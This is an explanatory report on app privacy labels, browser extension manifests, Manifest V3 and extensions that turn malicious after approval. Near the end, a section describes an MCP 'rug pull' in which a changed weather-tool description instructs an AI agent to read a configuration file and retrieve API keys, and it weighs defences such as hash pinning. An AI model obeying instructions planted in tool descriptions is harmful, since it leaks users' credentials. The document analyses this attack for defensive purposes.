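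Arkalakis and colleagues counted data as collected if an app accessed it, but Google requires developers to declare only data that leaves the phone. Their finding of undeclared collection in 69.2% of apps therefore probably overstates how many broke Google's rules. Their finding of undeclared sharing in 43.1% of apps is more reliable because it comes from network traffic, though Google's exemptions may cover some of that sharing.

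The 42% figure has a similar weakness, since a library may be inactive or its maker may count as a service provider under Google's rules.

Comparing labels with privacy policies gives weaker evidence, because the developer is responsible for both and either could be wrong. A policy may also cover the company's website and other products. According to MediaPost's *Mozilla Finds Contradictions Between Google Play Store Data Safety Labels, Privacy Policies* and Android Authority, Mozilla's "nearly 80 percent" combines 16 apps graded "Poor" with 15 graded "Needs Improvement", the latter including Gmail and WhatsApp.

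Khatun and Bello's figure of over 90% is also less dramatic than it looks, because they made 28 comparisons for each app, one for collection and one for sharing in each of 14 categories of data. If the language model had misread just 5% of these at random, about three-quarters of apps would have had at least one false mismatch. A more informative result is that the label and the policy disagreed in about a third of all comparisons.

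In the Vision Pro study, 77 of the 324 apps sent nothing during the test. Of the other 247, 188 (76%) had violations. In 64 apps, the developer declared in the label that the app didn't collect a type of data that it then sent. This is strong evidence that wrong labels are still common, at least on one of Apple's smaller platforms, but no study gives a reliable rate for a whole store.

### Mistakes and false statements

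Researchers can use network traffic to show that a label is wrong, but not whether the developer lied. Some errors don't benefit the developer, so they probably come from confusion or excessive caution. Khandelwal and colleagues found more than 3,500 apps whose developers had selected at least six of the seven possible purposes for every type of data. The labels of 11.5% of apps declared precise location data even though those apps had no location permission.

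Developers also contradict themselves between stores. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) compared about 100,000 apps available on both Android and iOS and found that 22% had labels that differed on whether the app collected any data. The makers of the video editor KineMaster, for example, declared no data collection on Google Play but declared collecting location and identifiers in the App Store. Some of the differences may not be errors, because the two versions of an app may behave differently.

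Code from other companies causes many of the mistakes. Developers often build in a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package for tasks such as showing advertisements or counting users, without knowing everything it sends. Xiao and colleagues looked for label guidance from the makers of 30 popular SDKs. They found guides for 18 and judged 14 of those incomplete, wrong or vague. AppsFlyer, for instance, stated that its SDK collected only coarse location, but the researchers saw it send precise coordinates, so a developer who trusted the guide would have unknowingly filled in a false label.

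Other cases are harder to excuse. An app for members of a trade union sent Social Security numbers to OneSignal, a company that handles notifications. OneSignal's SDK sends such information only if the developer writes code to pass it on, so the developer could have known. Appy Pie, which builds apps for other businesses, produced 15 apps with labels declaring no data collection, but the researchers observed one of them sending precise location to a server that Appy Pie owned. Arkalakis and colleagues also traced discrepancies to the app's own code, rather than to SDKs, in 41% of cases.

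Xiong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 119 of the apps with violations and got ten replies. Two developers agreed to improve their disclosures, four said they had relied on information from SDK makers, and five argued that their labels already covered the data. One developer thought that "Usage Data" covered a device ID, although Apple has a separate category for it. These replies suggest that some developers misunderstood the form. But ten replies are weak evidence about the other developers, and anyone who had lied would have had little reason to answer.

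Honest developers may also be at a disadvantage. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data. A developer who leaves that data off the label can avoid the loss and may never be checked.

### Whether people read labels

The fall in demand suggests that at least some people read labels. However, *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites a study in which most users didn't know that Apple's labels existed.

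Xiang, Pei and Yue (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels*, asked 190 Android users in the US about their habits in 2024. About 53% agreed that they had often reviewed the Data safety section before installing an app, and 61% said the same of the permission list. The second figure is probably too high, because the permission list takes several steps to reach. Felt and colleagues watched people install an app at a time when permissions were much harder to miss, and only 17% looked at them.

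The same study gives better evidence on whether people understand a label once they read it. Participants opened a simulated version of each source and ticked which data the app might collect. After reading the Data safety section, 75.8% of them got at least 80% of the options right, compared with 34.5% after reading a shortened privacy policy. For data sharing, the figures were 55.4% and 13.6%. Participants did less well on the purposes of collection, where they scored slightly higher after reading the privacy policy.

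So labels are fairly easy to understand, at least for people told to read them. But the researchers scored answers against what each developer had declared, not what the app did, so someone who understood a false label would be marked correct and still be wrong about the app.

### Reasons for using certain functions

Apple's privacy manifests are meant to make some declarations easier to check. A privacy manifest is a file inside the app that Apple can read automatically. In it, developers can list the data the app collects and the internet domains it uses for tracking. They must also give reasons for using certain iOS functions that could help with fingerprinting, such as those that report disk space.

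Developers write purpose strings in their own words, but for these functions they must choose from reasons Apple has approved. Apple began emailing developers about missing reasons on March 13, 2024. Since May 1 of that year, it has rejected new apps and updates that use one of the functions without declaring a reason (Wals, 2024, *How to add a privacy manifest file to your app*).

Apple's *Privacy updates for App Store submissions* extends the requirement to commonly used SDKs when a developer adds one to an app. The SDK must include its own manifest, so the company that wrote the code has to make the declaration. That makes sense because many developers know little about the SDKs they use, though the faulty guides show that SDK makers can make mistakes too.

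Apple's scan can detect that an app calls the disk-space function without a reason in its manifest, but not whether the developer uses the function to check if a download will fit or to help identify the phone.

The Vision Pro study suggests that developers mostly fill in the part that Apple checks. Xiong and colleagues found privacy manifests in 84 of the 324 apps. All 84 manifests included reasons for using the restricted functions, but only 30 listed any collected data. Some of the other 54 apps may have collected no data.

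The researchers judged 41 of the 84 manifests inaccurate. In 23 of these, the developer had declared that the app did no tracking, but the app sent data to a known tracking domain. Some of these 23 declarations may have followed Apple's rules, because Apple's definition of tracking depends on what a company does with the data, and network traffic doesn't reveal that.

### Firefox's data-collection declarations

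Mozilla put a similar declaration into the manifest of browser extensions, which are small programs that add features to a browser. Under Mozilla's *Announcing data collection consent changes for new Firefox extensions* (2025), the developer of any new Firefox extension has had to declare since November 3, 2025 what personal data it collects or transmits. A developer whose extension collects nothing has to declare that too:

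```json
"browser_specific_settings": {
  "gecko": {
    "data_collection_permissions": { "required": ["none"] }
  }
}
```

Firefox shows the declaration during installation, next to the permissions the extension requests, and the user can accept or refuse. This makes it harder to miss than an app store label. If an extension requires no data collection, the message begins with "The developer says", according to Mozilla's reply to a developer's question. Elbitar and colleagues had similarly recommended attributing the reasons in permission prompts to the developer.

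heise online's *Firefox* (2025) reports that the rule at first exempted updates to existing extensions, but that a developer who has used the new declaration once has to keep it in later versions. Mozilla planned to extend the rule to all extensions in the first half of 2026.

Mozilla blocks a submission if the declaration is missing or set incorrectly. But the declaration doesn't limit what the extension can send, so a developer can declare "none" and still ship an extension that transmits any data it can access.

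Apple, Google and Mozilla therefore check different parts of these declarations, mostly when a developer submits the software:

| Declaration | What the company checks | When | What the check can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's privacy label | That the developer has provided one | When the developer submits a new app or an update | Whether any of it is true |
| Google's Data safety form | That it is complete, plus any errors that Google's app review catches | When the developer submits a new app or an update | Whether the developer has declared everything |
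| Reasons in Apple's privacy manifest | That there is an approved reason for each restricted function | At upload, since May 2024 | Whether the reason is the real one |
| Firefox's data-collection declaration | That it is present and in the correct form | At submission, since November 2025 for new extensions | Whether the extension sends anything else |

A limit in the operating system is much harder to get around. The Vision Pro's system processes eye and hand movements itself and doesn't pass the raw data directly to apps, and apps need the user's authorization for other sensitive sensor data. Xiong and colleagues recorded 3,452 violations, many involving device information and identifiers. Only 46 involved data specific to the headset, and none of those contained raw sensor readings. A 20-minute test could have missed some transmissions, but 39 of the apps they examined contained code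 to use the more sensitive sensors, so a lack of interest from developers doesn't fully explain the absence of such data.

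## Browser extension manifests

Extensions for older versions of Firefox could do anything the user could do on the computer. An extension meant only to change how a page looked could also read or overwrite any file and start other programs. Most developers meant no harm, but few were security experts, and a malicious website could exploit a bug in their extensions to gain the same powers.

Barth et al. (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 (88%) needed less than all of this power. But Firefox couldn't simply have taken the excess away, because 76% of the extensions used functions more powerful than necessary. For instance, an extension might save its settings with a general function that can write to any file. Before a browser can restrict such an extension, it has to offer a narrower function for saving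 settings.

Google adopted the researchers' proposed design for Chrome's extension system. In the manifest, the developer lists the privileges the extension needs, and Chrome blocks all others. The developer must also split the extension into content scripts and a core. Content scripts run inside web pages and can read and change them, but can otherwise only send messages to the core. The core runs outside any page and can use all the privileges in the manifest. A website that takes over a content script therefore doesn't automatically get the core's privileges.

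Chrome also isolates content scripts from the code of the pages they run in. Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains that a content script and the page's code can both change the page and see each other's changes, but they can't exchange references to JavaScript objects. A website therefore can't replace a content script's functions.

Most other browsers eventually adopted Chrome's system. Firefox took a while, and researchers were still looking for ways to secure its old extensions five years later (Onarlioglu, Buyukkayhan and colleagues, *Sentinel*, 2015).

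### A Chrome manifest, line by line

This is a manifest for an invented extension that saves recipes:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage", "cookies"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://recipes.example/*"],
  "content_scripts": [
    { "matches": ["https://cooking.example/*"], "js": ["find-recipe.js"] }
  ],
  "optional_permissions": ["bookmarks"],
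  "optional_host_permissions": ["https://*/*"]
}
```

The `permissions` line names parts of the browser's API. Here, `storage` lets the extension save its own data, and `cookies` lets it use cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use for purposes such as keeping people logged in.

The `cookies` permission does nothing by itself, because Chrome also requires a host permission, which lets an extension act on the pages of named websites. This extension has a host permission for recipes.example, so it can read that site's cookies, but it gets an error if it tries to read a bank's. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, host permissions also let an extension insert scripts into a site's pages, fetch data from the site and monitor network requests.

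The `content_scripts` entry makes Chrome run `find-recipe.js` on every page of cooking.example. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that the entry's URL pattern only controls where content scripts run and doesn't give access to any other API. But a content script can read whatever is on the page, including a password as the user types it. An extension with no host permissions can therefore still read every page the user visits if its content scripts run on all sites.

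The two optional lines list permissions that the extension can request at runtime, but only in response to a user action such as clicking a button. Recipe Saver could start with access to two websites and request access to another when the user wants to save a recipe from it.

Chrome turns some of the permissions in an extension's manifest into warnings that the user sees before installing it. A request for access to all sites produces a warning that the extension can "read and change all your data on all websites". Manifest V2, an older version of the format, listed host permissions and API permissions together. A sample manifest in *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) has `webRequest`, an API for network requests, in the same list as the patterns that cover every website.

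As on Android, the browser limits an extension to the permissions declared in its manifest but doesn't stop the developer from declaring more than the extension needs. Google's *Protect user privacy* tells developers not to "future proof" their extensions by requesting permissions they might need later.

### All sites or just the current page

Google gives the example of a web clipper, an extension that saves a copy of a page when the user clicks its icon. The developer can't know in advance which pages users will want to save. The developer could request access to all sites, or instead request `activeTab`, which grants temporary access to the page in the current tab.

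| | All sites | `activeTab` |
|---|---|---|
| When access starts | At installation | When the user clicks the icon, chooses the menu item or presses the shortcut |
| What it covers | Every page on every site | The current tab |
| When it ends | When the user restricts or removes the extension | When the user moves to another site or closes the tab |
| Warning at installation | Yes | No |
| What an attacker gets by taking over the extension | Every page the user visits | Only pages on which the user invokes the extension |

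If the user clips a page on example.com, the clipper keeps its access when they move to example.com/foo but loses it when they go to chromium.org. Clipping the page takes the place of a permission prompt, as choosing an item in a picker does on a phone.

In PicPerf's *Avoiding a "Host Permission" Review Delay When Publishing a Chrome Extension*, the developer of an image-saving extension describes switching to `activeTab`. The old manifest listed two permissions and a content script that ran on every page. The new one removed that script and listed four permissions, yet gave the extension less access. Counting the entries in a manifest is therefore a poor way to judge how much an extension can do.

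The developer apparently wanted to get through Google's review faster. A reply in *Feature Request*, a discussion about extension permissions, explains that reviewers don't need to examine `activeTab` as closely as broad host permissions because it grants temporary access to only the current site, after the user takes an action.

*How to avoid "Access your data for all websites" permission* notes that an extension that relies on `activeTab` can't act on a page until the user invokes it. This works for a web clipper but not for an ad blocker, which has to act on every page as it loads.

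Mozilla also made Firefox's `activeTab` stricter for frames in Manifest V3. Many pages use frames to display content from another website, and users can't easily tell where that content comes from. But a narrow permission protects people only if developers can do their work with it, and a participant in the same bug report concedes that developers who need those frames now have to request access to all sites, which is far more dangerous.

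### How common dangerous permissions are

*The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011) compared Chrome extensions with Android apps, which at the time also got their permissions at installation. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Felt explains that an install-time permission system is meant to alert people to malware and to limit what an attacker gains from a bug in an honest developer's software. Neither works unless dangerous permissions are uncommon. If every extension has them, people can't use permissions to identify the malicious ones, and a bug in a typical extension exposes a great deal.

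Slides for *Is this App Safe?* (2018) report that popular Chrome extensions requested more permissions, and suggest that popular software has more features and so needs more access. People who choose popular extensions because they seem safe may end up granting more permissions.

In the same slides, the average Chrome extension requested about one dangerous permission, compared with two or three for the average Android app. The lower number doesn't necessarily mean less access. Chrome had only eight permissions in this analysis and Android had 137, so each of Chrome's could cover much more. For example, access to all websites, including the user's email, bank and medical records, counts as a single permission.

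That permission is common among popular extensions. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*, found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to all sites. A warning that appears for 94% of these extensions is almost no help in deciding which one to avoid. The figure shouldn't be generalized to all Firefox or Chrome extensions, because less popular ones may request less access. It also predates most extensions' move to Manifest V3, but developers can still request access to all sites under V3, so there is no obvious reason for a large drop among extensions that need to work everywhere.

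### What the design did for flawed extensions

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012), Carlini, Felt and Wagner tested how well Chrome's design limited the harm from real mistakes in extensions. They took the 50 most popular extensions and 50 random ones from June 2011. They used each extension, read its code and built a working attack for every flaw they found. They didn't look for malicious extensions.

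A study found 70 flaws in 40 extensions. In 27 of those extensions, at least one flaw was in the core, where an attacker can use all of the extension's permissions.

Isolation from web pages worked very well, and only three extensions had flawed content scripts. Developers still made mistakes, but isolation limited the harm. In six extensions, a content script inserted untrusted text into a page in a way that let the text run as code, but the code ran with the website's rights, not the extension's. In the core, which has no such protection, the same kind of mistake caused 20 of the 50 flaws.

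Because isolation worked, the split Chrome required between content scripts and core rarely mattered. To see whether it would have helped if isolation had failed, the researchers examined 61 extensions with sound content scripts and asked what an attacker could do after taking over a content script. In 38% of the extensions, the attacker could have used the core's privileges by sending it messages. AdBlock's core, for example, ran functions that the content script named, and a flaw in how it looked them up would have let an attacker run any code in the core.

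Of the 50 core flaws, 44 came from scripts or data that extensions loaded over unencrypted connections, where someone on the same public Wi-Fi network could alter them. Neither isolation nor the split protects against that, so the permissions in the manifest were the only remaining limit on the damage.

For each of the 27 extensions with core flaws, the researchers worked out the most an attacker could get:

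| What the worst flaw exposed | Extensions |
|---|---|
| Pages on all websites | 12 |
| Private data such as browsing history, or particular sensitive sites | 8 |
| Sites without sensitive data, or ways to annoy the user | 3 |
| Nothing, because the extension had no permissions | 4 |

Without permissions, all 27 extensions would have given an attacker access to everything the browser could do. The manifest therefore reduced the potential harm, though in 12 cases (44%) the attacker would still have gained access to every website. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 63%.

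The researchers had also expected careless developers to request more permissions, but found no sign of this. Developers who wrote insecure extensions could still write reasonable manifests. This is encouraging because a permission system is most useful if it works for developers who make other mistakes.

Optional precautions were much less effective. In 31 extensions, developers caused at least one flaw by ignoring one of two simple precautions, such as using an encrypted connection where one was available. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended banning unencrypted scripts and inline scripts (code written directly into a page's HTML), which they calculated would have prevented 47 of the 50 core flaws. The ban on inline scripts would have broken 79% of the extensions until their developers moved the code into separate files. Partly because of this study, Chrome 18 introduced a mandatory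 policy on scripts for extensions that used its new features.

More recent evidence suggests that developers still need this kind of help. *I have no idea how to make it safer* reports interviews with 21 extension developers, who often recognized the risks of their extensions but didn't know how to reduce them.

### What users make of the warnings

Kariryaa and colleagues surveyed 353 people who used browser extensions. Only 35% remembered having seen a permission dialog like Chrome's. Although 85% used an ad blocker, 142 people (40%) said that an ad blocker couldn't read their passwords on websites. An ad blocker with access to all sites can read them, and the most popular ad blockers have that access.

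The researchers then tested whether the dialogs helped. They built an extension with the combined permissions of five popular ones and took screenshots of the dialogs that Chrome, Firefox and Safari showed for it. Participants judged whether an extension could perform various actions, then saw one of the three dialogs at random and judged again. The score covered five actions that the permissions allowed, such as replacing advertisements or sending passwords to a server. A right answer added a point, a wrong one subtracted a point, and "I don't know" counted as zero.

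| Dialog | Wording for access to all sites | Average score (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.69 |
| Chrome | "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit" | 2.60 |
| Firefox | "Access your data for all web sites" | 2.16 |
| Safari | "Can read sensitive information from web pages", with examples such as passwords | 1.29 |

People who saw Safari's dialog recognized that the extension could read passwords, which the dialog mentioned, but they were less likely than other participants to realize that it could do the remaining four things. This surprised the researchers, who had expected examples to help. In the 2012 Android study, vague headings led people to imagine powers that apps didn't have. Safari's specific examples seem to have had the opposite effect, leading people to overlook powers the extension had.

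The scoring makes this comparison less certain. All five actions were possible, so someone who answered "yes" to everything would have got full marks without understanding anything. Chrome's sweeping phrase may have made people more suspicious in general, which would have raised their scores even if they understood no more. Even so, 30% of participants scored zero or less after seeing a dialog. The sample was also young and well educated and included many people from computer science, so the general public would probably do worse.

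### User control over sites

By October 2018, Chrome's store had more than 180,000 extensions, and nearly half of Chrome's desktop users had at least one. Google acknowledged in the Chromium Blog's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018) that host permissions had led to widespread misuse, both malicious and accidental, and gave users more control over those permissions.

Since Chrome 70, a user can let an extension run on all the sites it requested, only on chosen sites, or only when clicked. Google's *User controls for host permissions* explains that the last option makes the extension behave as if it had requested `activeTab`. The developer doesn't have to agree or change anything, much as GrapheneOS lets people limit any app to chosen contacts. But some features may stop working. For example, if an extension tries to read another site's cookies in the background, the attempt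 fails and Chrome doesn't tell the user why.

Google did not change existing permissions unless the user chose to restrict them. The new control therefore helped people who knew that an extension had too much access and looked for the setting, and the 2021 survey suggests there were few of them.

Google also began to review extensions with powerful permissions more closely and banned obfuscated code, which developers have deliberately made hard to read. Reviewers can't compare an extension's behavior with its manifest if they can't read the code. Over 70% of the malicious or rule-breaking extensions that Google blocked contained obfuscated code. Google didn't say how many legitimate extensions did too, so the figure doesn't show how reliable a warning sign obfuscation was.

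### Manifest V3 and remotely hosted code

A developer could also keep code from reviewers by submitting a harmless package that loaded a script from a web address after installation. The script would run with the permissions the user had granted, and the developer could change it at any time.

Manifest V3 bans remotely hosted code. Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* requires all of an extension's logic to be in the package the developer submits. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* says the ban covers files that run as programs, such as JavaScript, but not data. Under Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3*, an extension may still download a configuration file that switches features on or off, as long as the code for those features is in the package. Remote code is also still allowed in sandboxed pages, which have no access to Chrome's extension APIs.

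Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code lets reviewers see the code that will use the permissions, but it doesn't limit where an extension sends what it reads. An extension with access to all sites can upload every page using only code from its own package, and if reviewers miss this, nothing in Manifest V3 will stop it.

### The dispute over content blockers

By far the most controversial change in Manifest V3 was to how extensions block advertisements and trackers. Under Manifest V2, a content blocker could use the `webRequest` API to inspect each network request and decide with its own code whether to block it. Under V3, the blocker gives Chrome a set of rules through the `declarativeNetRequest` API, and Chrome applies them. For example, a rule might block every request to ads.example. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Chrome limits the number and complexity of these rules.

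Google justified the change on grounds of security and speed. The old API gave the same broad powers to every extension that used it, including malicious ones. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) explains that an extension with `webRequest` permissions can read a password as the browser sends it to a website. Chrome can also process a fixed set of rules more efficiently than an extension's own code. The limit on rules may matter less than it seems, since about 90% of the blocking rules in EasyList, a widely used filter list, went unused in typical browsing. (A rule that most people never need can still matter to someone who visits an unusual site.)

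Critics have contested both reasons. V3 stops most extensions from using `webRequest` to block requests but still lets them use it to watch requests, which weakens the security case. Google's documentation still lists monitoring network requests among the things host permissions allow. A malicious extension can also read passwords through a content script. The change therefore removes a useful capability from honest content blockers while leaving spyware with most of the access it needs.

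The new API helps honest developers who want less access. A simple blocker can hand its rules to Chrome without seeing what the user is doing, so a bug in it exposes much less. But Google could have offered that option without withdrawing the old one. A developer who thinks of a new way to block advertisements can now use it only if Chrome's rules can express it. Google decides what those rules can express, and it makes most of its money from advertising. Users therefore have to trust a company with a stake in the outcome, though this doesn't prove that Google acted to protect its advertising business.

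Google withdrew Manifest V2 over several years. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public V2 extensions in January 2022. Chrome began disabling installed ones for ordinary users in October 2024, and from July 2025 users could no longer re-enable them in the normal way. A hidden setting could still keep them running, but Chrome 150, scheduled for June 30, 2026, was due to remove it, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin and every other Manifest V2*.

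On August 31, 2026, Google removed the remaining V2 extensions from its store, including the content blocker uBlock Origin (CyberInsider, 2026). People with Chrome 138 or earlier can keep the copy they have, but neither the extension nor the browser will get updates, so they would give up security to keep a better blocker. Microsoft plans to phase out V2 extensions in Edge between January and April 2027, with more time for devices that organizations manage.

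## Software that turns harmful after it is approved

Users approve an extension once, but its developer can replace the code at any time. Chrome installs updates automatically and asks the user again only if the new version triggers a new permission warning. It then disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. For example, if an update to a hypothetical extension called Recipe Saver added access to a bank's website, the extension would stop working until the user agreed.

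### What counts as a new permission

Chrome compares the warnings, not the permissions themselves. Chromium's documentation lists several kinds of permission that a developer can add without a prompt:

- **Permissions without a warning.** Chrome treats some permissions, such as `storage`, as relatively harmless.
- **Permissions that a broader one covers.** An extension with access to all google.com sites can add maps.google.com, and one that can read the browsing history can add the list of most visited sites.
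- **Permissions the user granted before.** If a developer removes a permission in version 2 and restores it in version 3, Chrome doesn't ask anyone who installed version 1.

Chrome does this to show as few warnings as it can while keeping them accurate. But it can still disable an extension over a trivial change. In September 2025, a developer complained that Chrome had disabled his extension after a small bug fix that he thought requested no new permissions. A reply to his post, *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (Idrees, 2025), pointed out that he had added a host permission for `localhost:3000`, an address on the user's own computer that developers typically use for testing.

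Developers can lose many users when an update triggers a new permission warning. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes adding one permission, for changing website settings such as camera and cookie access. The extension lost 50,000 users within days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Some users may have read about the permission and rejected it, while others may simply never have turned the extension back on. Either way, developers have a reason to request broad access from the start, as they did under Android's old update rule.

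If an extension already has access to all sites, adding another site doesn't trigger a warning. Chrome's rule therefore doesn't apply if the extension starts stealing data from pages it used to leave alone.

### The Cyberhaven compromise

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data, and its Chrome extension monitors what they upload and copy. On December 24, 2024, a Cyberhaven employee received a phishing email. The sender posed as the Chrome Web Store and threatened to remove the extension, according to Island's *Cyberhaven and Extension Takeover Incident*.

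The link led to a real Google page, where the employee authorized the attacker's app, called "Privacy Policy Extension". This gave the attacker permission to publish new versions of Cyberhaven's extension. Nobody stole the employee's password, according to Cyberhaven's analysis (2024), although the company's chief executive had first written that the attacker compromised the employee's credentials. The employee's account had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but Google didn't ask for one when he authorized the app.

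The attacker took a clean version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension, added code that stole Facebook account data and login cookies, and submitted it to the store, where Google's reviewers approved it. Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, states that the malicious code was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on December 25 to 2:50 a.m. the next day, a little over 25 hours. Cyberhaven's security team took more than 22 of those hours to notice the code, then removed the package within an hour.

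The number of people who received the update is unknown. The often-quoted figure of 400,000 is the number of users the store listed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024). Only browsers that updated during those 25 hours got the malicious version, and in most cases the code stole data only from people who were logged in to Facebook and visited the site.

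Chrome didn't ask anyone to approve the new version. Gerste had examined the extension that autumn in *Beware the Cookie Monster*, and it already had the `cookies`, `scripting` and `webRequest` permissions and host permissions for every website. The attacker edited the manifest so that a new content script ran on every page, but when deciding whether to show a warning, Chrome treats access through content scripts like any other access to a site. If the permissions hadn't changed since Gerste's test, Chrome had nothing new to warn users about.

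The ban on remotely hosted code didn't help either. The attacker put the data-stealing code in the package, and the extension downloaded only a configuration file naming the target website. Reviewers could have found code that collected and uploaded data, but they couldn't have learned from the package alone that it would target Facebook.

Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites a count of over 30 other extensions, with 2.6 million users in total, that the same campaign may have compromised. Carnegie Mellon University's *Google Chrome Extensions Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a more careful breakdown of the roughly 30 suspicious extensions researchers found. Attackers had phished the developers of 20 of them, and the rest contained a tracking library that was dubious but complied with Google's policies.

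### Publishers who waited

Cyberhaven's attacker was an outsider. In other cases, the publisher who built up the users' trust also sent the harmful update.

*4.3 Million Browsers Infected*, by the security company Koi, describes a group it calls ShadyPanda. In mid-2024, five of the group's extensions, including Clean Master, began recording every website their users visited. They also downloaded new code every hour and ran it in the browser, so the group could change what the extensions did at any time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, these extensions had operated normally since 2018.

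The five extensions had about 300,000 users. Most of the 4.3 million users in the headline had other extensions from the same publisher, which Koi classed as spyware. The Hacker News (2025) cautions that the attackers may have inflated the download numbers to look legitimate.

A publisher can also buy a trusted extension. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) describes a campaign that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The criminals built 14 of the 19 extensions and bought the other five from legitimate developers, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). All 19 did what they advertised at first, and the criminals added the malicious code in later updates. The most popular one, which let people copy text from pages that block copying, had 80,000 users.

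### Tool definitions that change

MCP servers can also turn harmful after someone has approved them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rug pull" attack, in which a server behaves well until the user trusts it and then changes a tool's description. In the paper's example, a weather tool's description changes after the agent has called the tool three times. The new description contains instructions for the agent to read a system configuration file and retrieve API keys, which programs use to log in to other services. The attack is a demonstration, so it shows that rug pulls are possible but not how often they happen.

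An attacker gains nothing by putting instructions to Chrome in an extension's store description, because Chrome doesn't act on that text. But a model uses tool descriptions to decide what to do, so an attacker can redirect an agent by changing a sentence in a description, even if the tool's code stays the same. If the host application stores the user's approval under the tool's name, the approval will also cover the changed description.

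The code can also be harmful while the description stays harmless. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a Google Maps server whose code secretly contacts an address other than Google's. If a developer added this in an update, someone comparing the old and new tool definitions would see no difference.

Chrome can at least compare an extension's new permissions with its old ones, but MCP has no permission list to compare. Servers on the user's machine often run with all of the agent's operating system privileges from the day they are installed, so, like Cyberhaven's extension, they can turn harmful without requesting more. Remote servers are even harder to track because their operators can change the code without the user installing anything.

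### Which remedies would have worked

For three of these attacks, the table gives a judgment on whether each remedy would have stopped the attack. The ShadyPanda column covers the five extensions that turned harmful in 2024.

| Remedy | Cyberhaven | ShadyPanda | Changed weather tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again when permissions grow | No | Probably not | No |
| Staying on a version known to be safe | Yes | Yes | Yes, if this fixes the definition too |
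| Verifying who the publisher is | No | No | No |
| Requiring the developer's signature on each release | Yes | No | No |
| Store review | Possibly, but it failed | Possibly, but it failed | Not if the server can change the text later |
| Narrower initial access | Only by excluding Facebook | It would have limited the harm | Only if it also covers the agent's other tools |

**Renewed consent** could work better for tool definitions if the host application asked users to approve any change to the text, not just new permissions. An instruction to read a configuration file would look odd in a weather tool to someone who read it. But developers also change descriptions for harmless reasons, and users would get used to approving frequent prompts without reading them. For an extension like Cyberhaven's, asking about every update would achieve little, because users would see only a new version number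 from a company they trusted.

**Pinning**, or staying on a chosen version until someone decides to update, would have protected Cyberhaven's customers. So would a two-day delay before each update, since the malicious version lasted only about 25 hours. A short delay wouldn't have helped against ShadyPanda, whose update came out more than a year before Koi's report.

Pinning also delays security fixes. Gerste had found a flaw in version 24.8.2 of the same Cyberhaven extension that let a malicious website steal any cookie from a visitor's browser. The company fixed it in November 2024, a month before the compromise. A customer who had stayed on 24.8.2 would have avoided the attack but kept the flaw.

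A version number is only a label, so a stricter form of pinning uses a hash. This is a short value computed from the content, and it changes if the content does. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) stores a hash of a tool's specification and checks it again immediately before each call, so it would catch the changed weather description. Adding a tool also doesn't give the agent access to any more of the existing resources. But a hash of the specification can't detect a change in the tool's code. For a local server, the user could also pin a hash of the program, but a remote server's operator controls what runs there.

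**Publisher verification** fails when the publisher is the attacker or when an attacker can publish in the publisher's name. Clean Master had both the "Verified" and "Featured" labels. A signature on each release is more useful if the developer keeps the signing key separate from the store account. Ting reports that Cyberhaven's code-signing keys weren't compromised, so a signature check would have rejected the malicious version. But Cyberhaven complained in January 2025 that the store didn't let it sign the extension. The company planned to host the extension itself and have its desktop software check it for changes.

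Signatures don't help when a developer sells an extension, because the buyer can get the signing key too. A notice about the change of owner might have helped users of the five extensions that criminals bought, though the buyers could have tried to hide the sale.

**Store review** is the only one of these remedies that could in principle have caught all of the extension updates. Koi told The Hacker News that stores review extensions at submission and don't monitor them afterwards. That can't fully explain why the harmful updates got through, because Google reviewed and approved the malicious Cyberhaven update.

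Reviewers who only run an extension may miss harmful code that is switched off. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) describes an extension with 1.6 million downloads that contained code to record which websites people visited and upload the list daily. The code was inactive by default, so a reviewer would have had to find it in the package. Google and Microsoft removed the extension from their stores, but people who had already installed it remained at risk.

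Narrower initial access limits the damage and makes Chrome's consent rule more useful. The extension for copying blocked text could probably have relied on `activeTab`, since people need it only on particular pages. An update that tried to read every page would then have triggered a warning. Cyberhaven's extension had a better reason for broad access, because employees can leak data through almost any website. Excluding Facebook would have stopped this attack but left a gap in the monitoring.

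Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent an attack that stays within the permitted limits. Blocking the weather server's own access to files also isn't enough to stop the changed weather tool if the agent has a second tool that can read them, because the agent may follow the new description and use that second tool instead.

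## MCP tool annotations compared with enforced manifests

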